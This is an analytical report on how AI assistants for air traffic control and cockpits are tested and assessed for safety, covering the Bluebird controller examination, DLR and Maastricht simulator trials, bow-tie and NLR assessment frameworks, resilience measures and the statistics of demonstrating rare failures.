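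Kirwan calls the analysis, which two other safety culture experts endorsed, a "thought experiment". It is best read as a set of hypotheses, some of which conflict. A detailed record of a crew's reasoning would help investigators but, like CODA's log, could also reach the operators' managers.

Eurocontrol's questionnaire could help test these hypotheses. Researchers could survey control centres before and after they introduce an assistant, and compare the changes with those at similar centres without one. Some organisations already repeat the survey every three to five years, but that is too infrequent to catch early effects. The wording would also need care, because an item about trusting colleagues becomes ambiguous if staff start to think of the assistant as one.

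The HAIKU reviews provide little evidence about these effects so far. Most of the relevant questions fall under organisational readiness, and the FOCUS team could not answer many of them because the prototype was too far from entering service.

### Who judges the answers?

Most of the people who review a HAIKU prototype also built it. They know it best, which helps them find practical improvements, but they also have an interest in its success. Including pilots and controllers only partly corrects for this, because some of them are also involved in the design. The owner of the FOCUS design is a pilot, the owner of ISA is a tower supervisor, and a test pilot from Thales, one of the companies developing COMBI, works with its design team. Kirwan, who wrote the list, judges it "fit for purpose" because the teams found it useful and changed their designs. That is good evidence that the list is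 a useful design aid, but it does not show that it can serve as a safety test.

One published answer shows how much the result of a check depends on the assessor. The teams considered "Does the human trust the AI, but not over-trust it?" together with whether operators learn to recognise its malfunctions, and the recorded answer is yes. According to the justification, pilots and controllers did not over-trust the assistants because they knew these were prototypes, and nobody had taught them to recognise malfunctions. A stricter assessor would have answered no on training and "to be decided" on trust, because people may behave differently with a certified product.

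Kirwan reports no test of whether two assessors agree. Researchers could have two teams answer the list separately for the same prototype, but the percentage of matching answers would be misleading. Suppose each team answers yes to 80% of the questions and no to the rest. They would agree on 68% of them by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

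If the teams agreed on 80% of the answers, and 68% agreement was expected by chance, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The result would then depend heavily on who did the review, even though 80% agreement seems high.

The recorded answer to the question "Can the human detect errors by the AI and intercede accordingly?" is yes, because participants noticed when something was wrong. But the justification omits the number of errors, and the researchers might never have learned of an error that everyone missed. They could leave less room for judgement by planting a known number of errors in a simulation. Twenty would be a reasonable start, although operators who caught all 20 might still miss up to about 14% of such errors in the long run (the upper limit at 95% confidence, if the errors are independent).

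No HAIKU paper tests whether passing the review predicts safe performance. The number of yes answers would be a poor predictor because the questions differ widely in importance. An assistant could meet 164 requirements and still be dangerous if the operator had no independent way to check a critical reading. Six prototypes at different stages of development are also too few to compare review results with safety statistically.

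FOCUS allows a more modest test, because its review identified 27 issues for the designers to resolve or examine in the second trial. Researchers could check how many of the unresolved issues caused trouble for the 12 pilots, and how many of the pilots' problems the review had missed. The missed problems would matter most, since a team that relied on the review alone would have put the system into service with them.

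## Comparing automation with qualified air traffic controllers

HAIKU's teams mostly judged prototypes they had helped to build. Air traffic control has a more independent standard, because regulators define what people must be able to do before controlling live traffic. Project Bluebird in Britain gives software agents part of the examination that trainee controllers take. Researchers in Germany and the Netherlands have compared automation with controllers in other ways, by replacing one member of a two-person team with software support and by having software and a controller share a sector.

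### The Bluebird examination

More than 40 experts from the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter work on Bluebird, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird*. They built a digital twin, a simulated copy of the airspace that London Area Control Centre manages. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the twin as a place where AI agents can control traffic safely while qualified controllers assess them.

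The examination comes from Area Basic, a five-month course for all new NATS trainees that follows the UK regulator's requirements. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) used 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to adapt the examination for software. The exercises are set in Medway, a fictional sector NATS uses for training. Instructors grade human trainees on six competencies and agents on four of them.

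| Competency | What a trainee must do | Do agents take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keep aircraft at least the required distance apart, and make sure they would stay apart without further instructions | Yes |
| Controlling | Give timely and effective instructions that suit each aircraft's performance | Yes |
| Planning | Foresee conflicts and prepare for later traffic | Yes |
| Coordination | Agree with neighbouring sectors where and at what height aircraft will cross, and keep to it | Partly: the simulator sets the agreements |
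| Communication | Use correct radio phrases and respond to pilots | No: agents send text commands |
| Human factors | Show a good attitude to training and recover from mistakes | No |

Each agent controls traffic in three 30-minute exercises that NATS keeps hidden until the examination. An instructor watches each run, grades each competency on a four-point scale and gives written reasons. A certified assessor then uses all the reports to rate each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the agent must be satisfactory in every one to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. A small isolated error rarely leads to failure, but a pattern of errors can. People take part only as examiners, so the examination measures the performance of the software, not of a human-machine team.

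Carvell and colleagues also checked whether instructors agree with each other, which HAIKU did not do for its reviews. At least seven instructors scored each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between two instructors' scores was a moderate 0.59, and one instructor's report can matter a great deal when there are only three. However, the instructors were as consistent about agents as about trainees, so they can evidently apply the scale to software. The check did not cover the assessor's final decisions.

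### How the agents scored

Two prototypes took the examination. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts. Falcon uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for efficient routes, repeatedly varying its plans and keeping the better ones.

| Agent and date | Good enough in | Not good enough in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
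| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

The written comments helped Hawk's developers. In January, three aircraft left the sector at the wrong height, one of them so far off that it affected two other sectors. In August, every aircraft reached its agreed height. The developers had also changed Hawk to detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance, and the assessor noticed the difference. But both rounds appear to have used the same three exercises, and the developers had read the comments on the first attempt. New exercises would be a better test of whether Hawk had improved in general.

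Both agents failed on safety even though neither let two aircraft get too close, so counting only losses of separation would have missed their failures. Trainees learn to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that remain safe if something goes wrong. If one aircraft needs to climb through the height of another that will cross its path, an agent might clear it to climb all the way because its forecast shows the two passing safely. A well-trained controller would stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have crossed, so that a slow climb or a radio failure does no harm. The assessor found several failures of this kind in Falcon's runs and six in Hawk's, along with one unsafe instruction from Hawk.

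The examination is less useful for finding the cause of a failure. The Bluebird team told CANSO that one agent's problem was processing power rather than its method. An instructor who sees a late instruction cannot tell whether the agent planned badly or its computer was too slow, a possibility that does not arise with human trainees.

Bluebird has also tried an agent in a copy of a real sector. According to the magazine Aerospace America, the agent handled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while controllers handled the layer above and then commented on the agent's work. The project planned live trials for 2026.

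### One controller instead of two

Because Europe is short of controllers, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) wanted to know whether one controller with software support could do the work of an executive controller and a planner. *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) reports on a simulator trial with seven controllers from Germany and Austria. The controllers worked an unfamiliar sector over north-west Germany, alone and in teams, with traffic at 40% and 80% of the sector's declared capacity.

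Controllers working alone had six tools, including one that highlighted conflicts in the next five minutes and one that automatically accepted requests from neighbouring sectors if they caused no conflict. They could also send basic instructions to every aircraft by data link instead of radio. The teams had neither the tools nor the data link.

| | Team, 40% | Alone, 40% | Team, 80% | Alone, 80% |
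|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed for separation | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Losses of separation, all runs | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft leaving at the wrong height, per run | 4.3 | 5.8 | 10 | 9.3 |
| Share of time spent speaking to pilots | 14% | 2% | 22% | 2% |
| Total flight distance, compared with team | – | +0.01% | – | −0.04% |
| Fuel, compared with team | – | +2.2% | – | −1.2% |

The separation result is encouraging, but it does not support the "increased safety" in the title. Hunger and colleagues report in their results that working alone with the tools increased safety, but acknowledge that the difference is not statistically significant. In answering their research question, they say more cautiously that working alone hardly impaired safety. The error counts are also higher than they would be in real operations, because the people playing pilots and neighbouring controllers deliberately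 left mistakes uncorrected. The controllers worked alone for 11 hours in total, so even with no loss of separation in that time, the true rate could be as high as one every four hours.

At 40% of capacity, controllers working alone let slightly more aircraft leave at the wrong height, although they had little to do. The difference was not significant. A plausible explanation is that checking these heights is the planner's main job, and the tool that highlighted conflicts did not highlight missed heights.

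The evidence on workload is mixed. Controllers rated their workload every three minutes using Instantaneous Self-Assessment, and the ratings did not differ significantly between working alone and working in a team. The analysis excluded unanswered prompts, which may have removed some of the busiest moments. Controllers answered the prompts faster when alone (6.6 seconds against 8.3), possibly because they had more spare capacity or because nobody was talking to them. In questionnaires from the same trial, they reported a slightly higher workload when alone.

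The environmental results are harder to believe. At 80% of capacity, each aircraft flew an average of 0.2 nautical miles less but reportedly saved 98 kg of fuel. Based on the paper's other figures, these aircraft burn about 12 kg per nautical mile, so the shorter distance should have saved only about 2 kg. Something else must explain most of the reported saving. The extra fuel use reported at 40% is doubtful for the same reason. The changes in distance are too small to matter much.

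A larger problem is that the trial changed the staffing, the tools and the means of communication at once. Hunger and colleagues consider the data link the main reason for the benefits, and say it would help two-person teams as well. They also assumed that every aircraft had it and that pilots answered as quickly as by voice, whereas data link responses today usually take two minutes. To separate the effects, researchers would need to test a two-person team with the tools and data link, and a single controller without them.

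The missing comparison also affects the economic argument. If a two-controller team can handle 60 aircraft an hour and one supported controller can handle 48, traffic per controller rises from 30 to 48, or by 60%. Hunger and colleagues cite an estimate that implies one controller without support could handle 62.5% of a team's traffic, or 37.5 aircraft an hour. On that estimate, the support would raise one controller's capacity by about 28%, not counting the cost of the technology.

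The trial also did not include a failure of the support tools. When the tools fail, a controller working alone has no colleague to notice a mistake or take over some of the work. High workload on a controller working alone contributed to the mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002.

### Sharing a sector with software

Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre wants software to handle routine flights from start to finish and controllers to handle the complex ones. This plan divides work by the complexity of the flights, whereas CODA reallocated work according to the controller's state. In *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, De Rooij (2025) tested ways of dividing the flights, using controllers from the centre and functioning rule-based software.

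In the first experiment, six controllers could pass any flight to the software and take it back at any time during a 95-minute run with 104 flights. The software suggested who should handle each flight based on how much it had to climb or descend, or on which part of the airspace it entered, or it suggested giving all flights to one side. Most controllers ignored the suggestions. Controllers delegated flights for 78% of the total flight time on average, but still issued 51% of the instructions. The software could not give an aircraft a shortcut, so controllers often took back a flight, sent it on a direct route and returned it to the software.

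This kind of sharing did not clearly reduce workload. Most controllers said afterwards that the software had helped, but their workload ratings during the run did not fall as they delegated more flights. They thought their situation awareness had worsened somewhat, and all of them said they paid less attention to the software's flights, which the screen showed in blue. One controller missed a conflict until an alarm sounded because the aircraft emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft". Controllers were responsible for resolving any conflict between one of their own flights and one of the software's, so they could not safely ignore the blue ones.

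The second experiment therefore tested whether a better allocation rule could prevent such mixed conflicts. Fourteen controllers handled the same 25 minutes of Brussels traffic twice, with about half the flights automated each time. They could not change the allocation.

- The flow-based rule gave the software all flights that had to change height by less than 5,000 feet, plus arrivals and departures at Amsterdam.
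- The interaction-based rule used a simulation of each flight's path without any action to avoid others. If two flights were likely to come within about 10 nautical miles of each other, both went to the controller or both to the software.

Under the interaction-based rule, controllers checked fewer mixed pairs for conflicts and more pairs of their own flights, as de Rooij had intended. Nine of the 14 preferred this rule, two preferred the flow-based one and three had no preference. All eight short-term conflict alerts occurred under the flow-based rule, each with a different controller. The main cause was a single traffic situation in which the software started the descent of Amsterdam arrivals too late, so the alerts are not strong evidence against the flow-based rule.

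Workload was significantly lower under the interaction-based rule only in the last five minutes. By then, controllers had 46% of the flights under that rule, compared with 63% under the flow-based rule, so they may have had less to do. The difference also came entirely from the seven controllers who used the flow-based rule first, which suggests that practice contributed to it.

The experiment assessed awareness through eye tracking and the controllers' own ratings. Controllers looked mainly at areas with many of their own flights, and this pattern was clearer under the interaction-based rule. They also tended to rate their awareness higher under that rule. Looking less at automated flights leaves more attention for the others, but also makes it harder to step in. A SAGAT-style test could have shown how much controllers still knew about the blue flights. Neither experiment included a run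 in which controllers handled all the traffic themselves, so the results cannot show whether sharing a sector with automation is better than not sharing it.

The second experiment allows a comparison of routes because half the flights were handled by the controller under one rule and by the software under the other. This gives 560 cases across the 14 controllers. The route was at least half a mile longer under the controller in 109 cases and under the software in 18. The software often turned aircraft towards their exit point sooner. However, some controllers gave aircraft a longer route only to avoid the Amsterdam arrivals that the software had left too high, so the software's mistake made the controllers' routes look less efficient.

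### What passing would show about a machine

The late descents illustrate a general problem with using human examinations to test software. An agreement between control centres requires Amsterdam arrivals to be at 25,000 feet ten miles before a point near the Dutch border. Any controller qualified for the Brussels sector knows this, but nobody had given the software the agreement. The software could descend aircraft and avoid many conflicts, and good performance on the other tasks would not have revealed the gap.

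An examination can cover only a small sample of the work, but examiners can draw wider conclusions about a trainee because certain abilities usually go together in people. A trainee who manages crossing traffic well can almost certainly understand a frightened pilot, notice an odd reply and ask for help when confused. Instructors have also watched that trainee in about 30 earlier exercises. Even then, trainees need more courses and supervised work with live traffic before they get a licence, because Area Basic is only the first stage of training.

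Whether software that passes a test also has untested abilities depends on how developers built it. Hawk may handle crossing traffic well but have no rule for an unusual request. Bluebird's examination does not test whether an agent can check that pilots have repeated instructions correctly, negotiate with other sectors to resolve a conflict, or control aircraft without a working transponder. These omissions are reasonable for a prototype, but passing would not show that an agent could do these tasks. Carvell and colleagues cite language models that passed medical and legal examinations as a precedent, but those results have the same limit, because a written examination for doctors relies on candidates having other abilities that patients need.

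Passing an examination also means something different for software because developers can copy and change it. A trainee's blind spot affects the sectors where that person works, but an agent's could affect every sector that uses it at once. A trainee also remains largely the same person after the examination, whereas the August 2025 version of Hawk was in effect a new candidate, and a later update could undo its gains.

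The marking may also favour software that works the way people do. Falcon scored lower than Hawk for controlling partly because it looks for highly optimised paths instead of using the orderly, repeatable techniques that trainees learn. Some of those techniques make up for human limits, such as the number of aircraft a person can keep track of, and software may not need them. But a controller who has to take over from an agent needs to understand its plan quickly, which is a good reason to mark down solutions that are safe but hard to follow.

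Despite these limits, the examination is worth using. It revealed a safety problem that a count of losses of separation would have missed, and the written reasons showed developers what to fix. It also lets researchers compare agents built in completely different ways against a standard that regulators and controllers already understand. NATS used a platform derived from Bluebird to assess human applicants in autumn 2025, which may make direct comparison with people easier (NATS, 2026).

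Failing the examination is more informative than passing it. An agent that cannot ensure separation in a beginner's exercise is not ready for real traffic. If it passes, it should then face harder tests, including some for abilities that examiners take for granted in people. Some of these tests would be easier to run with software than with trainees. For example, to check whether an agent ensures separation, researchers could stop it at hundreds of random moments, let the simulated aircraft continue under their last instructions, and see whether any come too close together.

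## Assessing safety and resilience before approval

An assistant that passes an examination or a simulator trial has met only a small sample of the situations it will face in service. Before approving it, a regulator needs good reasons to expect it to be safe in the others too. Regulators usually let the developer choose how to provide those reasons, according to SafeTeam's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025). In Britain the aim is to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing it further would take grossly disproportionate time, effort or money.

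### Bow-tie analysis

A bow-tie is a diagram of the causes and consequences of one unwanted event. The analysis starts from a hazard, which is an activity or object that could do harm, such as landing a heavy aircraft at high speed. The unwanted event, called the top event, is the point at which people lose control of the hazard. It sits in the centre of the diagram, with the threats that could cause it on the left and the harmful consequences that could follow on the right.

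Barriers lie between these elements. Preventive barriers stop a threat from causing the top event, and recovery barriers prevent or limit the harm from that event. Analysts can also add escalation factors, conditions that weaken a barrier. According to ICAO's *Summary of SRM methodologies and Tools* (2025), training material from the UN's aviation agency, a team can make a bow-tie with a flip chart and sticky notes.

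SafeTeam published no finished bow-tie for its assistants, so the one below is an illustration for its landing-approach assistant. Several of the barriers come from the *Runway Excursion Safety Risk Assessment* (2025), in which IATA, the airlines' trade association, analyses how aircraft run off runways.

- Hazard: landing an airliner.
- Top event: the aircraft is below 1,000 feet and outside the limits for a stable approach.
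- Threats: a controller asks the crew to keep their speed up, a shortcut leaves less distance to descend, the wind changes, or the crew extends the flaps late.
- Consequences: the aircraft overruns the runway, lands hard or strikes its tail on the ground.

| Barrier | Type | Provided by | How the assistant could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse an instruction that leaves too little time to slow down | Preventive | Operator (both pilots) | The crew accepts because it expects a warning if the approach goes wrong |
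| Correct speed and path before 1,000 feet | Preventive | Operator (pilot flying) | A vague alert makes the pilot search for the cause at a busy moment |
| Call out deviations | Preventive | Operator (pilot monitoring) | The absence of an alert suggests that all is well |
| STABILIZE alert four miles out | Preventive | Assistant | – |
| Go around | Recovery | Operator (both pilots) | A late alert encourages the crew to try to save the landing |
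| Runway overrun warning | Recovery | Other automation | Pilots used to nuisance alerts respond more slowly |
| Brake hard after touchdown | Recovery | Operator (pilot flying) | No obvious effect |

The operator provides five of the seven barriers, and the assistant could weaken four of those five. A developer who adds the assistant to the diagram only as an extra barrier would miss this.

A bow-tie can also make a weak barrier look strong. The go-around is the main recovery barrier here, but crews seldom go around when they should. A continued unstable approach is 80 to 100 times more likely to lead to an event such as a hard landing or tail strike, according to Civil Aviation Authority data in AIN's *Go Arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026).

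Barriers can also depend on each other. In a template for collisions with terrain, the UK CAA (2013) lists three ways for a crew to learn of the danger: a controller's call, an automatic warning and the view from the cockpit. All three rely on the same final barrier, the crew's escape manoeuvre, so none of them helps if the crew does not respond. The crew of Air France 447, for example, did not respond to the stall warning.

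The approach assistant has a similar weakness, because its help in preventing unstable approaches and its help with go-arounds both depend on the same prediction. If the model fails to predict an unstable approach, the crew gets neither kind of help. SafeTeam's concept also includes a clear indication once the aircraft breaks the stability limits. If this indication were based on measured speed and path, it would be a more independent barrier, because it would still work when the prediction had failed.

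The choice of top event affects the whole diagram. IATA places the top event later, when the aircraft can no longer stop in the expected landing distance, which makes an unstable approach a threat and a go-around a preventive barrier. Both versions are valid, but their numbers of preventive barriers are not comparable.

### Where bow-ties fall short

In September 2024, 21 members of the SafeTeam consortium spent two days at the UK regulator's offices testing bow-tie diagrams on AI assistants. They found them useful for simple chains of cause and effect but not for systems that learn or for the interaction between people and machines. They concluded that the technique is not appropriate for higher levels of automation.

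The participants reached that conclusion through group discussion and did not compare several methods on the same assistant. The conclusion also applies less to the approach assistant, which only supports decisions and does not learn in service. A bow-tie is a quick way to find out which barriers such an assistant affects. However, the standard diagram does not show well the effects in the last column of the table, which run from one barrier to another.

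SafeTeam lists several alternatives. The examples here are illustrations.

| Method | How it works | Example for the approach assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | Examines how each control action could be unsafe, for instance because it is missing or badly timed | The alert comes too late for the pilot to slow down |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Maps normal work and looks for small variations that combine into a problem | The speed request lasts slightly longer than usual, the tailwind is slightly stronger and the flaps come slightly later |
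| Goal Structuring Notation | Breaks a safety claim into smaller claims and links each to evidence | The claim "pilots notice when the assistant misses a problem" has no evidence yet |
| Bayesian belief network | Connects conditions through probabilities | A faulty airspeed signal raises the probability of a missed alert by a stated amount |

SafeTeam also suggests two older methods, fault trees and failure mode analysis. Researchers at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) are more cautious about these because engineers developed them for physical parts that break, and the methods have known limits when applied to software and human behaviour.

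SafeTeam does not determine which method suits its assistants best because it considers them too immature. In SafeTeam's regulatory review, the UK authority describes the approach assistant as being in its "discovery phase", although the project had placed it at technology readiness level 6. The reviewers consider it premature to take a regulatory position. They also question whether pilots need the assistant, since pilots in focus groups said they usually recognise an unstable approach themselves.

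### NLR's seven-step cycle

A bow-tie covers only safety, but an assistant can be safe and still fail because it slows traffic or leaves nobody clearly responsible for its mistakes. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) describes NLR's method for assessing ten performance areas together: safety, security, resilience, efficiency, human factors, liability, accountability, responsibility, and both environmental and societal sustainability.

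The assessment team first establishes how much authority the assistant has, how mature it is, which areas matter and which of the regulator's objectives apply. It then works through seven steps:

1. Set the objectives, scope and criteria. A criterion can be absolute, such as a maximum collision rate, or relative, such as "no worse than today".
2. Describe the whole system, including the people, procedures, equipment and assumptions.
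3. List the conditions that can vary, from ordinary delays in a pilot's response to equipment failures and extreme weather.
4. Combine these conditions into critical scenarios, each of which could seriously affect at least one performance area.
5. Assess each area in those scenarios, using methods suited to the area and to the maturity of the design.
6. Combine the results and rate each area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. If the evidence cannot separate two ratings, the area gets both.
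7. If the uncertainty is too great for a decision, collect better data or use better methods and return to step 5.

If an area is unacceptable, or too many are only tolerable, the designers change the system and the team assesses it again. Otherwise, the team turns its assumptions into requirements for the next stage. For example, if the team assumed that a communication link fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, the real link must meet that limit. The method does not cover assistants that keep learning in service.

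### Applying the cycle to ISA

Stroeve and colleagues tried the method on ISA, the runway-sequencing assistant from HAIKU. They assessed seven areas, leaving out security and the two kinds of sustainability. They defined their criteria relative to current operations.

In one scenario, ISA calculates that a departing aircraft has time to take off before the next arrival lands, and moves it to the front of the order. The controller is dealing with something near the runway and doesn't notice the change until later, then hesitates before clearing the aircraft for take-off. By then the arrival is too close and has to go around. The outcome is worse if ISA's estimate of the arrival time is also wrong, for example because of unusual wind.

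In the other scenario, ISA proposes landing the arrival first, but the controller disagrees and clears the departure. The arrival may have to go around if ISA was right, but if ISA was wrong, the controller has avoided an unnecessary delay. Requiring controllers always to follow ISA would therefore prevent some problems and cause others.

| Method | Reported effort | Examples of what it produced |
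|---|---|---|
| Safety scan with 108 questions | 2 people, 1 day | Nobody had analysed hijacks or fuel emergencies |
| User requirements workshops | 10 people, 5 days | ISA should suggest at most the next three aircraft |
| Task analysis | 4 people, 2 days | Timeline of what ISA and the controller each know |
| Hazard and operability study | 7 people, 1 day | Controllers need training to spot false alarms |
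| Review against 95 of HAIKU's human factors requirements | 6 people, 1 day | ISA does not show how uncertain it is |
| Simulation with controllers | 8 people, 90 days | Sequence changes should be easier to see |
| Interview about responsibility and liability | 2 people, 1 day | Developers' responsibilities are undefined |

If everyone worked for all of the time listed, the simulation took about 90% of the effort. The methods that took less effort found several of the most serious gaps.

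In the hazard and operability study, a group went through the task step by step and used guide words to imagine how each step could go wrong. For "not done", they imagined ISA failing to detect that an arrival is too fast, and for "other than", a false alarm about an arrival at normal speed. The group considered the false alarm more serious because it could create a dangerous order and damage trust, whereas a controller would probably catch the fast arrival unaided. But they noted that a controller who had come to rely on ISA might catch it late, so the ranking depends on how carefully controllers keep watching.

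In spring 2025, eight tower controllers used ISA in a simulator of Alicante's tower, with up to 40 arrivals and departures an hour. They valued it as an extra safety net but found it somewhat too cautious. Stroeve and colleagues judge its effect on efficiency neutral, but they report no comparable runs without ISA, so the trial is weak evidence on whether operations were better or worse than today's.

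| Area | First prototype | Final prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, resilience, human factors, accountability | Anything from unacceptable to acceptable | Tolerable or acceptable |
| Responsibility | Anything from unacceptable to acceptable | Anything from unacceptable to acceptable |
| Liability | Not assessed | Unacceptable or tolerable |
| Efficiency | Not assessed | Tolerable |

The improved safety rating is hard to justify. Stroeve and colleagues list undetected sequencing errors as a possible cause of runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway without permission. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether controllers notice these errors. Under their own rule for uncertain results, "unacceptable" should have remained a possible rating until someone had tested this.

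The resilience rating has a similar problem because ISA's model for predicting arrival times was trained on about 1,000 hours of training simulations, with roughly 10,000 landings, and may do worse with real winds and unusual aircraft. Stroeve and colleagues recommend testing it on real flights and deliberately including wrong advice in future simulations. Both tests should be done before resilience is rated favourably.

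The trade-offs are the most useful part of the assessment, because a team that assessed only efficiency would probably have recommended adapting ISA to each controller. Controllers differ in how much space they leave between aircraft, so adapting to them could make ISA more efficient. But colleagues would then receive different advice for the same traffic, which could complicate teamwork and training. The change could also make ISA less useful as a safety net and increase the controllers' liability if something went wrong.

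Stroeve and colleagues conclude that their methods appeared fit for purpose. The design team accepted their recommendations, which suggests they were practical. However, the researchers did not compare the framework with any other method, and Kirwan also wrote HAIKU's list of requirements. ISA was not ready for the next stage, a test in an operational tower.

### Four abilities of a resilient team

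A list of scenarios cannot include everything that might happen. Resilience engineering therefore asks how well people, equipment and organisations adjust when something unexpected occurs. Erik Hollnagel, one of the founders of the field, identified four abilities that a resilient organisation needs. ISA can illustrate them:

- Respond: deal with a disturbance when it happens. If ISA stops working, the controller must still be able to order the traffic by hand.
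- Monitor: watch for signs of trouble, both outside and within the team. An airport could compare ISA's predicted landing times with the actual ones.
- Learn: draw the right lessons from experience, including from days when nothing went wrong. The organisation developing ISA had not yet decided how it would do this.
- Anticipate: prepare for conditions that may arise later. The safety scan did this when it asked about hijacks and military activity.

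An assistant can improve one ability and weaken another. ISA can detect a fast arrival earlier than a controller would, which helps with monitoring. But a controller who rarely sequences traffic without it may respond more slowly when ISA fails.

Much of aviation's resilience comes from its operators. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, cites an analysis of major incidents that pilots prevented from becoming catastrophes. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of them, and no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction in more than 45% of those cases, so pilots had to deal with faulty equipment without written guidance in about a quarter of all the incidents. The analysis includes only successful rescues and therefore does not measure how often improvisation fails. Still, an organisation could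 lose some of these rescues if an assistant left its operators less able to improvise.

### Measuring lost capacity

One way to put a number on resilience is to add up the performance lost between a disturbance and full recovery. Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed this measure in 2003 for communities hit by earthquakes. For an air traffic sector, it is:

loss = ∫ (normal capacity − actual capacity) dt

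Suppose a sector normally handles 40 aircraft an hour. Its assistant fails, and for 20 minutes the controllers can handle only 25 an hour. Capacity then recovers evenly over the next 30 minutes.

- While capacity is reduced: (40 − 25) × 20/60 = 5 aircraft
- During the recovery: ½ × (40 − 25) × 30/60 = 3.75 aircraft
- Total: 8.75 aircraft

Researchers could use this number to compare two backup procedures for the same failure. If the lost capacity is 8.75 aircraft with one and 5 with the other, the second restores capacity more effectively.

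But the number doesn't measure safety. The controllers may have reduced traffic to 25 aircraft an hour because that was all they could handle safely. If they had kept accepting 40, the loss would have been zero, even if two aircraft had nearly collided. The number also doesn't measure how hard the controllers had to work to restore capacity.

The measure cannot distinguish a mild disturbance from a severe one either. A sector that drops to 5 aircraft an hour for 15 minutes and then recovers at once also handles 8.75 fewer aircraft than normal, but a near-total stop is probably harder to manage than a partial slowdown.

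The effect on passengers depends on demand. If demand is only 25 aircraft an hour, nobody is delayed. If it stays at 40 an hour, a backlog of 8.75 aircraft builds up and cannot clear, because the sector has no spare capacity. If demand falls to 30 an hour after the recovery, the backlog clears in about 53 minutes.

An assistant can also appear to reduce resilience by improving normal performance. Suppose it raises the sector's usual capacity to 48, and a failure again cuts capacity to 25 for 20 minutes, followed by a 30-minute recovery. The loss is now 13.4 aircraft, even though capacity is at least as high at every moment as in the first example. Researchers should therefore report the actual capacity over time along with the loss.

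The measure mostly reflects the ability to respond. A team that anticipates a problem and prevents it has no disturbance to measure.

### Why testing cannot prove that failures are very rare

Many aviation safety targets concern failures so rare that no trial could be expected to produce one. If failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

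e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 hours without a failure, for example, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100 hours. Turned round, the formula gives the amount of testing needed to support a target:

| Target failure rate | Failure-free testing needed | Time in one simulator running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
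| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

The third row shows SafeTeam's limit for drone collisions, and the fourth shows the usual target for a catastrophic failure condition in a large airliner. One failure during the test would raise the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developer changes the software, the earlier test hours may no longer count.

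Simulations can run much faster without people. Ten thousand computers, each simulating flights at 100 times real speed, could complete 3 billion hours in about four months. But the result would apply only to the simulated world. If the developer left out a certain kind of icing, for instance, the simulations would not show how the assistant handles it, however many hours they ran. A simulated pilot also reacts only in the ways its programmer thought of.

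### What developers use instead

Engineers assess physical equipment by estimating how often individual parts fail and calculating how those failures could combine. Two independent units that each fail once in 10,000 hours will rarely fail in the same hour. This calculation depends on the units failing independently, but an operator and an assistant often don't, because a complacent operator overlooks more of what the assistant misses.

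Software does not wear out, so its developers rely largely on development assurance. They trace each requirement to the code and its tests, with stricter checks where an error could do more harm. Stroeve and colleagues cite an analysis that found existing standards may not adequately cover machine learning, partly because they lack methods for checking training data. EASA's concept paper therefore adds "learning assurance", which covers the data and the training process.

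According to Neogi and colleagues, conventional safety assessments also require analysts to describe how they expect the crew to respond to each failure, but crews do not always respond as designers anticipate. After the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked standards committees to address this problem. The industry still has no well-established guide to checking assumptions about crew responses, and these will become harder to justify as assistants change the crew's role.

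Developers can also concentrate their testing on dangerous situations. Suppose an assistant can cause an accident only during a particular traffic conflict that occurs once in 1,000 hours. To meet a target of one accident in 10 million hours, it may fail in no more than one in 10,000 of these conflicts. Demonstrating this takes 30,000 simulated conflicts without a failure, instead of 30 million hours of mixed traffic. This approach works only if developers know how often the conflict occurs and know that nothing else can trigger the accident.

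Subset simulation finds rare outcomes in stages. Suppose one simulated landing in a million ends in an overrun. Random simulation would need about 10 million landings to produce ten overruns. With subset simulation, a developer runs 1,000 landings, keeps the 100 that came closest to an overrun, uses them to generate more landings at least as close to one, and again keeps the worst tenth. After six rounds and roughly 6,000 landings, the remaining cases represent the worst one in a million. CORDIS lists a paper by Lukas Beller and colleagues that uses the method to assess go-around procedures supported by a predictive assistant.

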